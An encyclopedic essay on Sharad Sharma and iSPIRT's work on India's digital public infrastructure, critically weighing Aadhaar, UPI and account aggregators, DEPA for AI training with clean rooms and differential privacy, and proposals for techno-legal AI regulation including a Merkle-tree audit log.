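# Sharad Sharma on digital public infrastructure and inclusive global AI governance

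## Sharad Sharma, iSPIRT and India's digital public infrastructure

Sharad Sharma is an Indian technology executive and a co-founder of iSPIRT, a volunteer-run think tank in Bengaluru that helped design India's national systems for digital identity, payments and data sharing. Sharma argues that other countries should build similar shared public systems, that governments should write legal rules into these systems, and that the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania) should have a real part in governing artificial intelligence. Much of this argument is based on what India has built since 2009.

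Early in his career, Sharma held senior research and development posts at AT&T, Lucent, Symantec and Yahoo, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sharad Sharma*, and co-founded Teltier Technologies, a wireless start-up that Cisco later bought. In 2013 he launched iSPIRT, the Indian Software Product Industry Roundtable, with three other software executives. He was later appointed to a central bank committee on the problems of small businesses, a government committee to promote digital payments, and a technology committee of the securities regulator, according to ThePrint's *‘All about helping Rajni’*. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General named him to a new advisory body on AI, as reported in The Tribune's *Eminent technology experts from India named to new AI advisory body*. He later sat on the committee that drafted India's 2025 AI governance guidelines.

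### What iSPIRT does

iSPIRT designs systems and persuades other people to build and run them. Meghana Reddyreddy and Tanuj Bhojwani, two of its core volunteers, set out the method in a post for iSPIRT. Volunteers pick a problem that needs both a state agency and private firms, draft a vision of the solution and promote it in public. A first group of banks and start-ups then commits its own resources and works with the volunteers on an early version. Government partners, such as the Reserve Bank of India (the central bank), develop the public side with them and publish draft specifications for comment. Only after that do other firms join. In ThePrint's account, sympathetic officials also win over other ministries and see the paperwork through, and the finished system passes to the government or a non-profit body. The think tank had about 180 members at the time of that profile, nearly all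 part-time. About ten worked full-time for a living wage.

Digital public infrastructure, or DPI, is the general name for shared, interoperable digital systems, such as identity, payments and data exchange, on which governments and companies build services. The term became official during India's presidency of the G20 in 2023, when a report by the G20's Global Partnership for Financial Inclusion, *G20 Policy Recommendations for Advancing Financial Inclusion and Productivity Gains*, described DPI as "interoperable, open, and inclusive systems" for essential, society-wide services. A system can count as public without being owned by the state. Smriti Parsheera, a lawyer and policy researcher, explained in a 2024 essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Center for the Advanced Study of India that the government owns some Indian systems, while a non-profit company with banks as its shareholders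 owns the main payment system.

Techno-legal regulation means building a legal requirement into a system's design so that the system itself enforces or records compliance. For example, to stop banks from learning more about a customer than they need, a regulator would ordinarily write a rule and send inspectors to check compliance. India's identity system instead limits the information a bank receives. *The design of digital financial infrastructure* (D’Silva, Filková and colleagues, 2019), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the organisation of the world's central banks, describes how this works. When a bank asks the system to authenticate someone, the system returns only "yes" or "no", so the bank gets no extra information that it could misuse. The system also does not record where or why the bank asked.

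### One person's path through India Stack

India Stack is the name for India's set of such systems. iSPIRT usually explains its layers through the example of Rajni, a vegetable seller whom the volunteers based on a real person they met on a village visit in 2014.

Rajni first enrols in Aadhaar, the identity system. She gives her name, date of birth, gender and address, along with a photograph, fingerprints and iris scans, and gets a random 12-digit number. To open a bank account, she goes to a local shop that acts as the bank's agent, because Indian rules require someone to see a new customer in person. She puts a finger on a reader. Aadhaar compares the print with its record and, with her authorisation, passes her photograph and basic details to the bank. This electronic check replaces paper documents and, by one estimate that D'Silva and colleagues cite, cuts the bank's cost from $15 to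 about $0.07.

She could have opened the account without Aadhaar, but she needs it for the welfare payment. India's Supreme Court has ruled that the state may require Aadhaar for subsidies and benefits but not for bank accounts. The government sends the money directly to her Aadhaar-linked account through the Aadhaar Payment Bridge, and no local official handles any cash.

Rajni spends the money through the Unified Payments Interface, or UPI. She installs a payment app from her own bank, another bank or a company such as Google, and connects her account to it. The account now has an address that looks like an email address. At the grocer's she scans a printed code and confirms the amount. UPI carries the instruction between her bank and the grocer's bank, and the money moves at once, at any hour. Only regulated banks can transfer funds over UPI, so the payment stays inside the supervised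 banking system even when a technology company supplies the app.

Her transactions also create records that a lender might accept as evidence of income. A third layer, the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), is designed to transfer those records with her permission.

### The argument for copying it

Serving poor people through ordinary banking tends to lose money. ThePrint puts the cost of sending a loan officer to someone like Rajni at about 1,500 rupees, when the loan she needs may be 500. Cheap identity checks and cheap payments change that sum, and since every bank uses the same rails, no bank has to build its own. (The cheap loan was still a hope rather than a fact when ThePrint wrote. Small tax-paying businesses could borrow this way; street vendors could not yet.)

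Open standards are supposed to let firms compete on equal terms. Sharma told ThePrint that card companies had offered to halve their 1 per cent commission on a repayment like Rajni's. He saw little use in moving a commission from a moneylender to a multinational card company, and UPI was the alternative. With UPI, a customer of one bank who uses Google's app can pay a customer of another bank who uses a rival app, so no app can trap its users by refusing to connect.

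iSPIRT attaches a political argument to the economic one. Its slides for a UN trade and development meeting, which iSPIRT addressed to other countries, present the Indian approach as protection against monopoly, authoritarianism and "Digital Colonisation", meaning dependence on foreign platforms. They urge countries to build together and quickly. An iSPIRT question-and-answer page is more specific about the last danger: India should own the underlying platforms, and Indian firms should then win on a level playing field, without protectionism. Some countries have already taken up related designs. An open-source identity platform inspired by Aadhaar, with Sharma on its executive committee, had enrolled more than 40 million people in the Philippines by November 2021.

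The monopoly claim holds for the payment apps but much less well for UPI, the system they run on. Parsheera points out that the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI, is the only body the central bank has authorised as an umbrella entity for retail payments. The central bank set out in 2019 to create a competitor, but five years later it had approved none, saying that no applicant was innovative enough. Parsheera calls the result "alt big tech", a state-backed gatekeeper that sets the technical standards for everyone else. A country that copies UPI would need to decide what to do about such a gatekeeper, and India has not shown how to handle one.

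### Has it brought people in?

Indians use these systems heavily. UPI handled 24.72 billion transactions worth 31.13 trillion rupees in November 2026, according to IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). The volume was 21 per cent higher than a year earlier, and the average transaction was roughly 1,260 rupees, so these are mostly everyday purchases. In the first half of 2026, UPI accounted for 86.7 per cent of India's payment transactions by number, according to central bank figures reported in IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes in H1* (2026). Aadhaar processes about 100 million authentications a day, its chairman Neelkantha Mishra said in Business Standard's *Aadhaar prepares to scale authentications to 300 million a day* (2026).

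Heavy use by people who already had accounts is not inclusion, though. Advocates of DPI usually cite the figure of 47 years as evidence of inclusion.

D'Silva and colleagues used 2011 data from 121 countries to fit a line relating income per head to the share of adults with a bank account. On that line, account ownership rises from 30 to almost 80 per cent as income per head rises from $5,000 to $20,000. Using the International Monetary Fund's 2008 growth forecasts for India, they calculated that the country would not be rich enough for the line to predict 80 per cent ownership until 2055, 47 years after the forecasts were made. India reached 80 per cent in 2017.

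The paper calls this "one rough estimate", which seems right. No survey of account ownership existed for 2008, so even the starting point (about one adult in four) is projected back from later data. More importantly, the calculation compares India with what its income would predict, not with an India that lacked Aadhaar, so the 47 years include the effect of anything else that pushed account ownership above the predicted level. The acknowledgements also thank Sharma and two other iSPIRT volunteers for "extensive collaboration", so the paper's assessment of their work is not wholly independent.

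Later accounts gave the number with less caution. The 2023 G20 report, as quoted in The Week's *World Bank hails India's digital success story in G20 key document* (2023), puts the journey at "up to 47 years without DPIs", where the original had compared India with "traditional growth processes". The report's foreword, quoted in Deccan Herald's *India has used digital public infrastructure to achieve 80% financial inclusion*, credits the DPI approach outright.

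An obvious rival explanation is Jan Dhan, a national drive to give people basic bank accounts that the government launched in 2014. Banks had opened almost 380 million of these accounts by December 2019. The timing fits, since account ownership rose from 35 per cent of adults in 2011 to 53 per cent in 2014 and 80 per cent in 2017. UPI can have had little to do with this rise because it only began operating in 2016. Aadhaar is a better candidate, because it gave applicants the proof of identity that the drive required and made each check cheap. Jan Dhan and Aadhaar probably worked together, and the 47-year figure doesn't show how much each contributed. The G20 report itself acknowledged that other policies "were critical", including national efforts to expand account ownership, in a passage that Bureaucrats India's *World Bank’s big thumbs up to India’s Digital Public Infrastructure* reproduced.

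India's 45-point rise in account ownership was the largest of any country in the sample, and the gap between men and women shrank from 17 points to 6. But many of the new accounts went unused. Nearly half of all Indian accounts were inactive in the data behind the IMF's *A digital infrastructure known as the India Stack is revolutionizing access* (2021), the highest figure in the world. Those data are old, but they date from the years of the rise.

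### Who gets shut out

Civil society groups objected to Aadhaar from early on. Raghunath (2026), in *Data in India's Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI)*, traces their complaints about surveillance, poor connectivity and, above all, the link between the new identity system and the subsidised grain that the poorest families depend on. If the fingerprint reader fails or the paperwork is wrong, a family entitled to food may not receive it.

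Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied a government requirement for Aadhaar authentication at ration shops in the state of Jharkhand. The experiment covered some 15 million beneficiaries, and a random draw decided which sub-districts got the requirement first. Their 2020 working paper reported that the fingerprint check alone did not reduce theft from the programme. The check made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household, and it cut benefits by 10 per cent for people who had not previously registered an Aadhaar number.

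Later the state used the electronic records to decide how much grain to send to each shop. This stage was a natural experiment, not a randomised one. Theft fell a great deal, but so did the amount that genuine beneficiaries received. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms as a whole.

Defenders of Aadhaar reply that corruption excludes people too. In Raghunath's account, Nandan Nilekani, the technologist who led the project and a mentor to iSPIRT, seems to have won over Narendra Modi's government with this argument after the 2014 election. A minister later praised Aadhaar as a way to reach the poor "without the middlemen". The Jharkhand results give the defenders some support, since corruption fell. But they also show that the state saved the grain that no longer leaked, while families lost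 rations because of errors.

Mishra defends Aadhaar by arguing that convenience and trust have driven its wider adoption. That may well be true of people opening brokerage accounts, but it is weak evidence about welfare, where claimants have no choice. Parsheera describes official orders to deny services and benefits to people without Aadhaar. The Jharkhand findings also matter for techno-legal regulation in general. A rule that a machine enforces without exception is only as fair as the records it relies on, and a shopkeeper who knows the family can no longer overlook a mistake in them.

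### Private volunteers and public systems

When such a system fails someone, it is hard to say who should answer for the design. Parsheera traces India Stack to "an idea promoted by an industry think tank", and finds that the agencies running these systems mostly judge for themselves whether the systems are safe and inclusive, often without an independent regulator. The company behind UPI falls outside India's Right to Information Act, so citizens cannot use that law to demand its documents. Some critics quoted by ThePrint accuse iSPIRT of ruining people's privacy for profit.

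iSPIRT's answer is largely about money and conflicts of interest. It takes no funds from government, venture capitalists or multinationals, and it says that no single company dominates its donors. Volunteers must declare their interests, and those who work on policy may not invest in start-ups that benefit from their own advocacy. Sharma gave ThePrint the example of Sanjay Jain, who stopped lobbying government on financial inclusion after becoming a venture investor. Reddyreddy and Bhojwani add, in the post for iSPIRT, that volunteers only advise on technology standards and related expertise, never recommend vendors, and leave all licensing to the authorities.

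These rules are stricter than many lobby groups would accept, and they address the charge of profiteering, but they do less to make iSPIRT accountable. iSPIRT both wrote and enforces them, and some of its donors are also market partners. By its own account, the wider public can comment only after volunteers and early partners have agreed on a vision and built a first version. An anonymous member told ThePrint that the group owed its progress since 2009 to "keeping a low profile", which is a poor fit for a group that designs public infrastructure.

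In 2017 Kiran Jonnalagadda, a founder of the Internet Freedom Foundation and a critic of Aadhaar, alleged that Sharma had used an anonymous Twitter account to harass him. Sharma apologised shortly afterwards and proposed principles for dealing with critics, including "no trolling, no anonymity".

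## DEPA: from consent-based data sharing to AI training

DEPA, the layer of India Stack that shares a person's records with their permission, began as a response to a problem with consent. *The design of a data governance system* (Tiwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem and a remedy. Sharma wrote it with Siddharth Shetty, also of iSPIRT, and two economists at the Bank for International Settlements, Siddharth Tiwari and Frank Packer.

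Privacy laws in most countries give people rights over their data, but people rarely manage to use them. A company asks for consent once, at sign-up, in terms broad enough to cover almost any later use. The customer wants the service, has little idea what the data are worth, and agrees. The records then sit in the separate systems of banks, shops and clinics, in incompatible formats, so even a customer who knows their value has trouble taking them elsewhere. According to a summary of the paper's longer version by MediaNama, an Indian technology policy news site, the four authors thought that European and Californian privacy rules might favour big firms because compliance costs small entrants more.

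Their remedy is to ask for consent each time, just before the data move, and in narrow terms. Each request must specify which data the company wants, why, for how long, and who will process them. The person can later revoke consent, have the data deleted, and audit what happened. Auditing requires a machine-readable record of every permission she gave.

Few people could police all this for themselves, so the authors wanted governments to mandate a licensed intermediary, the consent manager, to advocate for the person whose data are at stake. An industry body would certify the participants and settle disputes under rules from a public regulator. A separate organisation would maintain the technical standards, since the authors saw risks in a government that participates in a market while also regulating it and setting its standards.

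### One loan application

In Indian finance, the consent managers are called account aggregators. Suppose Rajni, the vegetable seller, has a history of UPI payments and wants a loan. She enrols with an account aggregator, tells it which institutions hold her records, and then applies to a lender.

The lender chooses a request from a fixed set of templates. The lender might ask for six months of bank transactions, only to assess this application, and promise to keep them for no more than thirty days. The aggregator puts the request to Rajni. If she agrees, the terms become a consent artefact, a machine-readable record of what she has allowed. The aggregator sends the request to her bank, which verifies it and returns encrypted data for the aggregator to pass to the lender. The aggregator can see who is sending data to whom but cannot read the data.

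The system went live in September 2021. By mid-April 2022, nine banks with 215 million eligible accounts could supply data, and 35 lenders and other firms could request it. Those firms made about 230,000 requests in the first thirty weeks. The banks answered 90 to 95 per cent of them successfully, and responses took seconds on average. Tiwari and colleagues took these results as a sign that the system could work at scale. The results show that the software worked, but about one request for every 900 eligible accounts is a small trial by Indian standards.

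The paper acknowledges a larger gap. Once the lender has Rajni's transactions, the architecture cannot assure her that the lender uses them only for the loan or deletes them after thirty days. The paper proposes closing this gap with a confidential clean room, a protected computing environment where the lender could analyse the data and take away the result without ever holding the data.

### Why one consent does not cover training

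A lender can use Rajni's transactions to make a decision about her. But to build the model that makes such decisions, a developer needs the records of many borrowers, including people who defaulted years ago. iSPIRT proposes to meet this need with DEPA for AI Training. In the iSPIRT post *DEPA is India’s structural response to AI’s prevailing political economy*, volunteer Raj Shekhar describes its aim as letting developers learn from data in hospitals, banks and public bodies without those institutions giving up control of it.

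Two other volunteers, Hari Subramanian and Sarang Galada, explained for iSPIRT why the consent artefact can't simply be extended to AI training. Asking millions of people for consent is impractical, and people who face constant requests stop reading them. Models can also memorise pieces of their training data and reveal them to strangers, which no borrower can foresee when she agrees to a data transfer. Removing names is weak protection, because someone can often identify people by matching "anonymous" records with other data.

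Revocation is even harder. A lender can delete a bank statement, but training spreads a single record's influence across a model's parameters, possibly billions of them, and retraining the whole model may be the only sure way to remove it. The right to withdraw, a central condition in the 2022 paper, is therefore mostly ineffective once training ends.

### A training run, step by step

Subramanian and Galada use the example of three drug companies working on the same rare disease to illustrate the replacement. Each has trial data on a few hundred patients, too few for a good predictive model. None wants to show its data to the others. The patients agreed to share data only with the company that ran their trial, and many can no longer be reached.

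First, an organiser, which iSPIRT calls a data collaborative, signs an electronic contract with each company. The contract sets out in code which data the project may use, for what purpose, with what privacy safeguards and for what payment, so software can refuse a job that breaks the terms.

Each company then encrypts its data and uploads it to a confidential clean room. The processor isolates the clean room from the rest of the machine, so even the cloud company running the machine cannot look inside. iSPIRT's slogan that "data never changes hands" can mislead, because the data does travel, though nobody at the other end can read it.

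The clean room can get the keys to decrypt the data only after its processor issues an attestation, a cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine and is running the agreed code. iSPIRT gives the most detail on this step for a sister system, DEPA Private Inferencing, which applies finished models to personal data. In that system, a non-profit called Samyog approves the code and runs the key service. The service releases a key only after a successful attestation, in a form that works only inside that clean room. Samyog's administrators cannot read the keys.

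Inside the clean room, the software joins the three datasets and trains the model, adding random noise as it goes. It deducts the run from a privacy budget, a cap on how much all uses of the data together may reveal. Only the model and the logs come out, and only the authorised developer can decrypt the model.

These protections all depend on the processor's isolation. Anyone who defeats it can read the data, regardless of the contract's terms. iSPIRT names Intel, AMD, ARM and Nvidia as suppliers of the technology, so a project meant to reduce India's dependence on foreign platforms relies on foreign chip designers for its central guarantee.

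### What the noise guarantees

The clean room hides the data during training, but it does not prevent the finished model from memorising a patient's data. Differential privacy is meant to limit that risk.

Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one includes a particular person and the other does not, and let S be any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private, with parameter ε, if for every such pair and every S:

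Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Adding or removing one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. If ε is 0, no one's record affects the result, so the model can learn nothing from the data. If ε is small, someone who studies the model can tell very little about whether Rajni was in the data, let alone what her record contained.

Opacus, one of the software libraries that DEPA for AI Training supports, gets this effect by changing how a model learns. At each step it works out how each record would alter the model, caps the size of that alteration, adds the capped alterations together and mixes in random noise. The cap keeps any one record from having a large influence, and the noise covers the influence that remains. (This method needs a slightly looser definition, which adds a very small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality.)

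Every use of the data reveals a little more. Under the simplest accounting rule, basic composition, the ε values add because the probability ratios multiply. The table covers three uses of one dataset at ε = 0.5 each. Its last column shows the highest chance a combined result could have with Rajni's record included, if it would have a 10 per cent chance without her record.

| Uses so far | Total ε | Largest probability ratio | A 10% chance becomes at most |
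|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 16.5% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 27.2% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 44.8% |

If this dataset's budget is 1.5, the third use exhausts it and the system must refuse a fourth. Engineers have tighter accounting rules for runs with thousands of small steps, but the budget still runs out eventually.

Someone has to set the privacy budget and decide whether the guarantee covers a person or a single record. The mathematics doesn't determine either choice, and together they decide how much protection a patient gets. If a patient has three scans in the data and the guarantee of 0.5 covers one scan, her own guarantee weakens to 1.5, the same as in the bottom row of the table. This could easily happen when hospitals pool records of patients they have in common.

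### The 2026 Handbook

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published a draft Handbook for DEPA for AI Training on 30 October 2026. It prepared the document with iSPIRT, and Sharma spoke at the launch in Bengaluru, according to Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026). The Handbook describes a "Data Deadlock", in which useful data stay in separate institutions because sharing them is risky and seldom worth the trouble. It proposes a data exchange platform, electronic contracts, secure computing environments and differential privacy. The scheme is for bulk data without names and is separate from the account aggregators, which will continue to handle individual records with consent.

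The draft claims the "potential to unlock $500 billion in AI-driven value" for India's economy by 2030. It also points to a credit gap of 20 to 25 trillion rupees for small businesses, an estimate from a central bank expert committee (probably the one on which Sharma sat). The $500 billion figure was projected before any trial. *India's DEPA Framework* (Abrar, 2026) reported that pilots in finance and healthcare were still being planned.

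So far, iSPIRT's *DEPA-Training* offers developers worked examples that train models to outline brain tumours on MRI scans and to predict loan defaults. When iSPIRT released these examples, the software could not yet fine-tune large language models.

Private Inferencing is further along and already in commercial use. In the first such use, a financial technology company asks a bank whether one of the company's customers already has an account there. The bank's clean room returns yes or no, and the bank never sees the query. iSPIRT counted more than 2 million such queries in the first two weeks, 99 per cent of them answered in under a tenth of a second. This is good evidence that clean rooms can work in ordinary business. But it involves only one yes-or-no question between two firms and no training, so it can't show whether a model trained with noise would be accurate enough to use.

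### Does protection replace permission?

The Handbook quickly drew criticism, and iSPIRT published an unsigned reply without naming the critics. According to the reply, they questioned the Handbook's treatment of individual consent, denied that the design was new, and complained that it served institutions and model builders but overlooked the people whose data is used.

The reply's best evidence on consent comes from Canada. In 2004 the Canadian Stroke Network required hospitals to get each patient's agreement before adding a record to a national registry. Of the patients who agreed, 6.9 per cent died in hospital, compared with 21.7 per cent of the others. A model trained only on patients who agreed would badly underestimate how often strokes kill, and would have the least data on the sickest patients.

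That is a strong case against making individual opt-in the only way into a medical dataset, but a much weaker one against giving patients any say. The reply does not discuss, for example, whether a hospital could tell patients about a project and let them opt out. The reply is about whether consent *alone* can protect people, and a critic can agree that it cannot while still wanting consent as well as clean rooms and noise. Differential privacy keeps a model from exposing a patient, but it gives her no way to object to the model's purpose.

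A 2022 paper that Sharma wrote with Tiwari and others is awkward for iSPIRT here. They exempted anonymised data from consent in most cases, provided the data met national standards. But they wrote that each person had "at least a partial claim" to "derived data", such as credit scores that a company works out from many people's records, and that sharing such data should need some form of consent. A model trained on millions of records seems to fit that description at least as well as a credit score does. In its defence, iSPIRT can point out that a 2020 draft of DEPA from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, already warned against relying on consent alone.

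The reply accepts that developers must get consent where the law requires it, but it is unclear when the law does. Subramanian and Galada argue that a clean room removes the need for consent to *share* data, since no third party receives the raw records. Training a model on those records is still processing, however. India's data protection law takes full effect in May 2027. Anandan (2026), in *India’s GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked*, explains that it allows processing either with consent or for a closed list of "legitimate uses", with conditional exemptions for research and statistics. An opinion piece for NDTV notes that neither the law nor the draft rules of 2025 explain how consent applies to model training. A hospital's cancer study might well qualify as research, but a bank's commercial credit model seems much less likely to.

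On the question of who benefits, iSPIRT answers that one person's record is worth almost nothing alone, so people need data collaboratives to bargain for them. It says electronic contracts could provide royalties or priority medical care, but also stresses that the infrastructure imposes no particular business model. Subramanian and Galada describe most collaboratives as for-profit firms that would collect payments from developers and pass them to data providers, which in the drug example are the three companies. The critics seem to be right that nothing yet guarantees the patients a share.

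### Old parts and smaller developers

Critics who found nothing new in DEPA pointed to Finland's health data authority, secure data environments in Britain's National Health Service, and a 2022 brain tumour project led by Penn Medicine in the United States. iSPIRT largely concedes that the components are old. It replies that Aadhaar did not invent biometrics either, and that the new part is a common set of rules that lets any data provider contract with any developer. The Penn project joined 71 institutions, but iSPIRT says they spent years negotiating special legal agreements and connecting their computers.

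This is a reasonable answer, and it shifts the dispute from originality to whether standard contracts save time, which a pilot could test. If they work, a new group of hospitals should be able to start training in a fraction of the time the Penn group took. Nobody has tried this yet, and much of the delay in such projects may come from hospitals' lawyers and ethics boards, who will not necessarily move faster because a contract is machine-readable.

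Shekhar also argues that shared safeguards would stop safety from being a barrier to entry. Privacy and accountability rules are becoming more demanding, and large companies can afford to build their own safeguards while start-ups cannot. If the safeguards are part of shared infrastructure, both can use them. This argument is consistent with the 2022 paper's concern about privacy laws and small firms, and it is probably right about the cost of compliance.

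However, cheaper compliance does not guarantee access to data. A hospital can still sell to the highest bidder, and large companies can use the same infrastructure. If three big developers use up a dataset's privacy budget, a start-up that arrives fourth gets nothing, however good its idea. Someone will have to ration the budget, and first come, first served would favour the firms that are ready first.

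### What happens to the model afterwards

Sharma sat on the committee that drafted the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), India's non-binding national framework. The committee had reservations about DEPA for AI Training, including that privacy tools can reduce a model's performance. Subramanian and Galada acknowledge this too, and their drug example shows how serious the problem could be. Hiding one person among a million takes little noise relative to the overall pattern, but hiding one among the thousand or so patients in three small trials takes far more, and may obscure the effect the companies are looking for. Differential privacy is therefore likely to reduce accuracy most for rare diseases, where pooling data would help most.

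The other reservation is that the architecture does little to control a model's effects after training. Even with every safeguard in place, a credit model can learn that street vendors in a certain district often default. A lender can then refuse Rajni on that basis, whether or not her records were in the training data. Differential privacy does not prevent this, because it limits what a model reveals about individuals and is designed to leave general patterns intact. The contract can restrict who receives the model and what they may do with it. But once the developer has decrypted the model and taken it away, the data providers are in roughly the position Rajni was in with her bank statement in 2022. They have a promise about how the model will be used but no technical means of checking, unless the developer agrees to run it in a clean room as well.

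## Techno-legal regulation in India's AI policy

A loan refusal like Rajni's may involve several firms. One supplies the data, another trains the credit model, and a bank uses the model to turn her down. If the refusal is a mistake, somebody has to work out who was responsible. In January 2025, a government subcommittee suggested that something similar to the consent artefact, DEPA's machine-readable record of permission, could help.

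Sharad Sharma was a member of the subcommittee, whose report the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published for public comment on 6 January. *Comments Submitted on the ‘Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development’* (Dadhich, Piotti and colleagues, 2025) quotes the key passage. The subcommittee doubted that "command-and-control" regulation, in which officials write detailed rules and check compliance, could keep up with AI. It wanted to supplement the law with technology, starting with something similar to consent artefacts. These new artefacts would give everyone in an AI system's supply chain a permanent, unique identity and record what each did. Regulators could then trace liability along the chain, and its members could divide that liability by contract. The subcommittee hoped that each firm would demand good behaviour from its suppliers, so that the industry would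 largely regulate itself.

The subcommittee also wanted periodic reviews to check that automated tools were secure, accurate and fair, and that they respected rights such as privacy and free speech, according to Mondaq's *Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025).

### Matthan's objections

A few days later, Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, argued in *The Report on AI Regulation*, a column for Mint, that consent artefacts were the wrong tool for finding out who is liable. Still, he welcomed most of the subcommittee's recommendations, including its view that India did not need a separate AI law, and he has written a book on embedding regulation in technology.

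His reasons were partly practical. Consent managers, the intermediaries that handle these artefacts, cannot establish a permanent identity for anyone or see the data they pass on. A consent manager could report that a lender sent a file to a developer, but not that the file was wrong. Matthan, who wrote that the idea "makes my skin crawl", also objected that turning DEPA into a tracking system would defeat its purpose of protecting privacy by design.

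Matthan read the proposal a little uncharitably. The subcommittee wanted something *similar* to consent artefacts, which could mean a new system that consent managers do not run. But consent artefacts were its only example, and Dadhich and colleagues made much the same complaint that these were not designed to identify every firm in a supply chain.

Other critics doubted the whole approach. Sridhar (2025), in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, could not tell whether "techno-legal" meant building legal duties into AI systems or just giving regulators better tools. Only the first would put new obligations on developers. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research group, asked whether central and state governments had the capacity to run such systems. It pointed to a land-records project in Andhra Pradesh that used a blockchain, a shared tamper-evident ledger, and had some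 success but also weakened local institutions and excluded marginalised people. The group wanted the government to work out how existing laws and regulators apply to AI before turning to technical solutions.

### iSPIRT's two replies

Four iSPIRT volunteers, Sunu Engineer, Subodh Sharma, Raj Shekhar and Harshit Kacholiya, answered Matthan on 3 September 2025 in iSPIRT's *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation*. Subodh Sharma is not Sharad Sharma, and neither reply names Sharad Sharma as an author. The volunteers' boldest claim was that techno-legal regulation is "the only practicable and scalable way" to regulate AI effectively.

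The volunteers wrote that India, with 1.4 billion people, has neither the thousands of judges it would need to rule on AI harms nor the auditors to check that companies comply. Companies could therefore break the rules and claim to follow them, and the people hurt first would be those who cannot afford a lawyer. By their reasoning, a system that refuses to run without the right permission, or that records every use automatically, should need far fewer officials to enforce the rules.

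The volunteers also thought that the case for technology was stronger when regulators did not know how a system might fail. When regulators can list the possible failures, they can rely about 80 per cent on law and 20 per cent on technology. Nobody can yet list the ways AI might fail, so the volunteers would reverse those proportions, start with a basic system and revise it as failures come to light.

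On privacy, they replied that a system can identify people without tracking them everywhere. Rajni would have a different identifier with each service, so two companies could not match their records by comparing identifiers. Aadhaar already offers a revocable substitute number based on this principle. The log would hold only metadata, such as which model ran, when, on which version of the data, and who was responsible. It would leave out the loan application and the model's answer. If a legal process required more detail, the system could release the minimum necessary.

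Shekhar wrote the follow-up, iSPIRT's *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation 2.0* (2025), with input from Engineer and a review by Subodh Sharma. He responds to the concern that any technology written into regulation will soon be obsolete by arguing that the law should specify the outcome and leave the method open. For example, a regulator would require developers to preserve privacy during training, and developers could choose differential privacy, federated learning (which trains a model across many computers without pooling their data), or something newer.

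These replies deal fairly well with Matthan's practical objections, mostly by shifting work away from consent managers. Developers and banks would write their own entries in a separate log, so consent managers wouldn't have to identify anyone or look inside a data transfer. Permanent identities are also much less troubling for companies, which already have registration numbers, than for people.

The privacy objection still partly holds. A record that someone applied to five lenders in a week reveals a good deal about her finances, even with no application attached. Separate identifiers help only as long as nobody can link them, and an investigator tracing a harm from a bank back to a dataset may need to link them. The volunteers acknowledged that powerful people who bypass the access controls could create a surveillance state, and they rely on strong cryptography to prevent it. But cryptography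 does not help against a request that the law allows. The January subcommittee had imagined the government itself asking for such tools to trace "unlawful information", according to *Submission of Comments from Public on the Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), by law students at the Cell for Law and Technology, NLIU Bhopal. The students wanted a much sharper definition of the term.

Shekhar's own reply also weakens the argument from scarce auditors. Rules about outcomes are more flexible, but somebody must judge whether each company's method achieves the outcome, and Shekhar asks for regular audits to check this. Automation might let the same auditors check more companies, but India would still need auditors, and judges too. Shekhar concedes that techno-legal approaches may not be suited to assigning liability or enforcing penalties "on their own". He presents AI Chain, iSPIRT's proposed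 log, as a source of evidence for auditors and courts, which is a more modest and believable claim than the one in the earlier reply.

### One refusal, four receipts

AI Chain is a tamper-evident log of who did what, with which model and data, across an AI system's supply chain. Subodh Sharma described it in iSPIRT's *DEPA AI Chain*.

Suppose three firms stand behind Rajni's refusal. A small lender provides records of past loans, a developer trains a credit model on them, and a bank uses the model. The lender's first dataset wrongly lists some repaid loans to street vendors as defaults. The lender notices and issues a corrected version, but the developer trains on the old one. Each step produces a receipt, signed by the firm responsible. With invented dates, the log might look like this:

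| Receipt | Date | Signed by | Operation | Data or model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 2 March | Lender | Releases dataset | Loans, version 1 |
| r₂ | 16 March | Lender | Releases corrected dataset | Loans, version 2 |
| r₃ | 30 March | Developer | Trains model | Credit model A, from loans version 1 |
| r₄ | 8 June | Bank | Scores customer "7F3K" | Credit model A |

An auditor can see at once from these receipts that the developer used version 1 two weeks after version 2 came out, even though the receipts contain no loan records and no reason for the refusal. Without the log, the auditor would have to rely on each firm's own files, and a firm has a motive to discard any that make it look bad.

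The auditor also needs to know that nobody has altered the receipts. AI Chain would use Merkle trees for this. A Merkle tree relies on a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the data changes the string completely, and with a good hash function, it is practically impossible to find two pieces of data with the same string.

Call the hash function H. The log hashes each of the four receipts, then hashes the results in pairs until only one is left:

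h₁ = H(r₁), h₂ = H(r₂), h₃ = H(r₃), h₄ = H(r₄)

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The log's operator publishes the root. To prove that the developer's receipt, r₃, is in the log, the operator gives it to the auditor with two hashes, h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor computes h₃ from the receipt, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines that with h₁₂ to compute a root. If the computed root matches the published one, this is the receipt that went into the log. If someone had changed "version 1" to "version 2" afterwards, h₃, h₃₄ and the computed root would all be different.

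The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each level has half as many items as the one below. For a log of 2^20 (1,048,576) receipts, the proof is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at a typical 32 bytes per hash. Doubling the log adds one hash. An auditor can use the proof to check one refusal without seeing anyone else's receipt.

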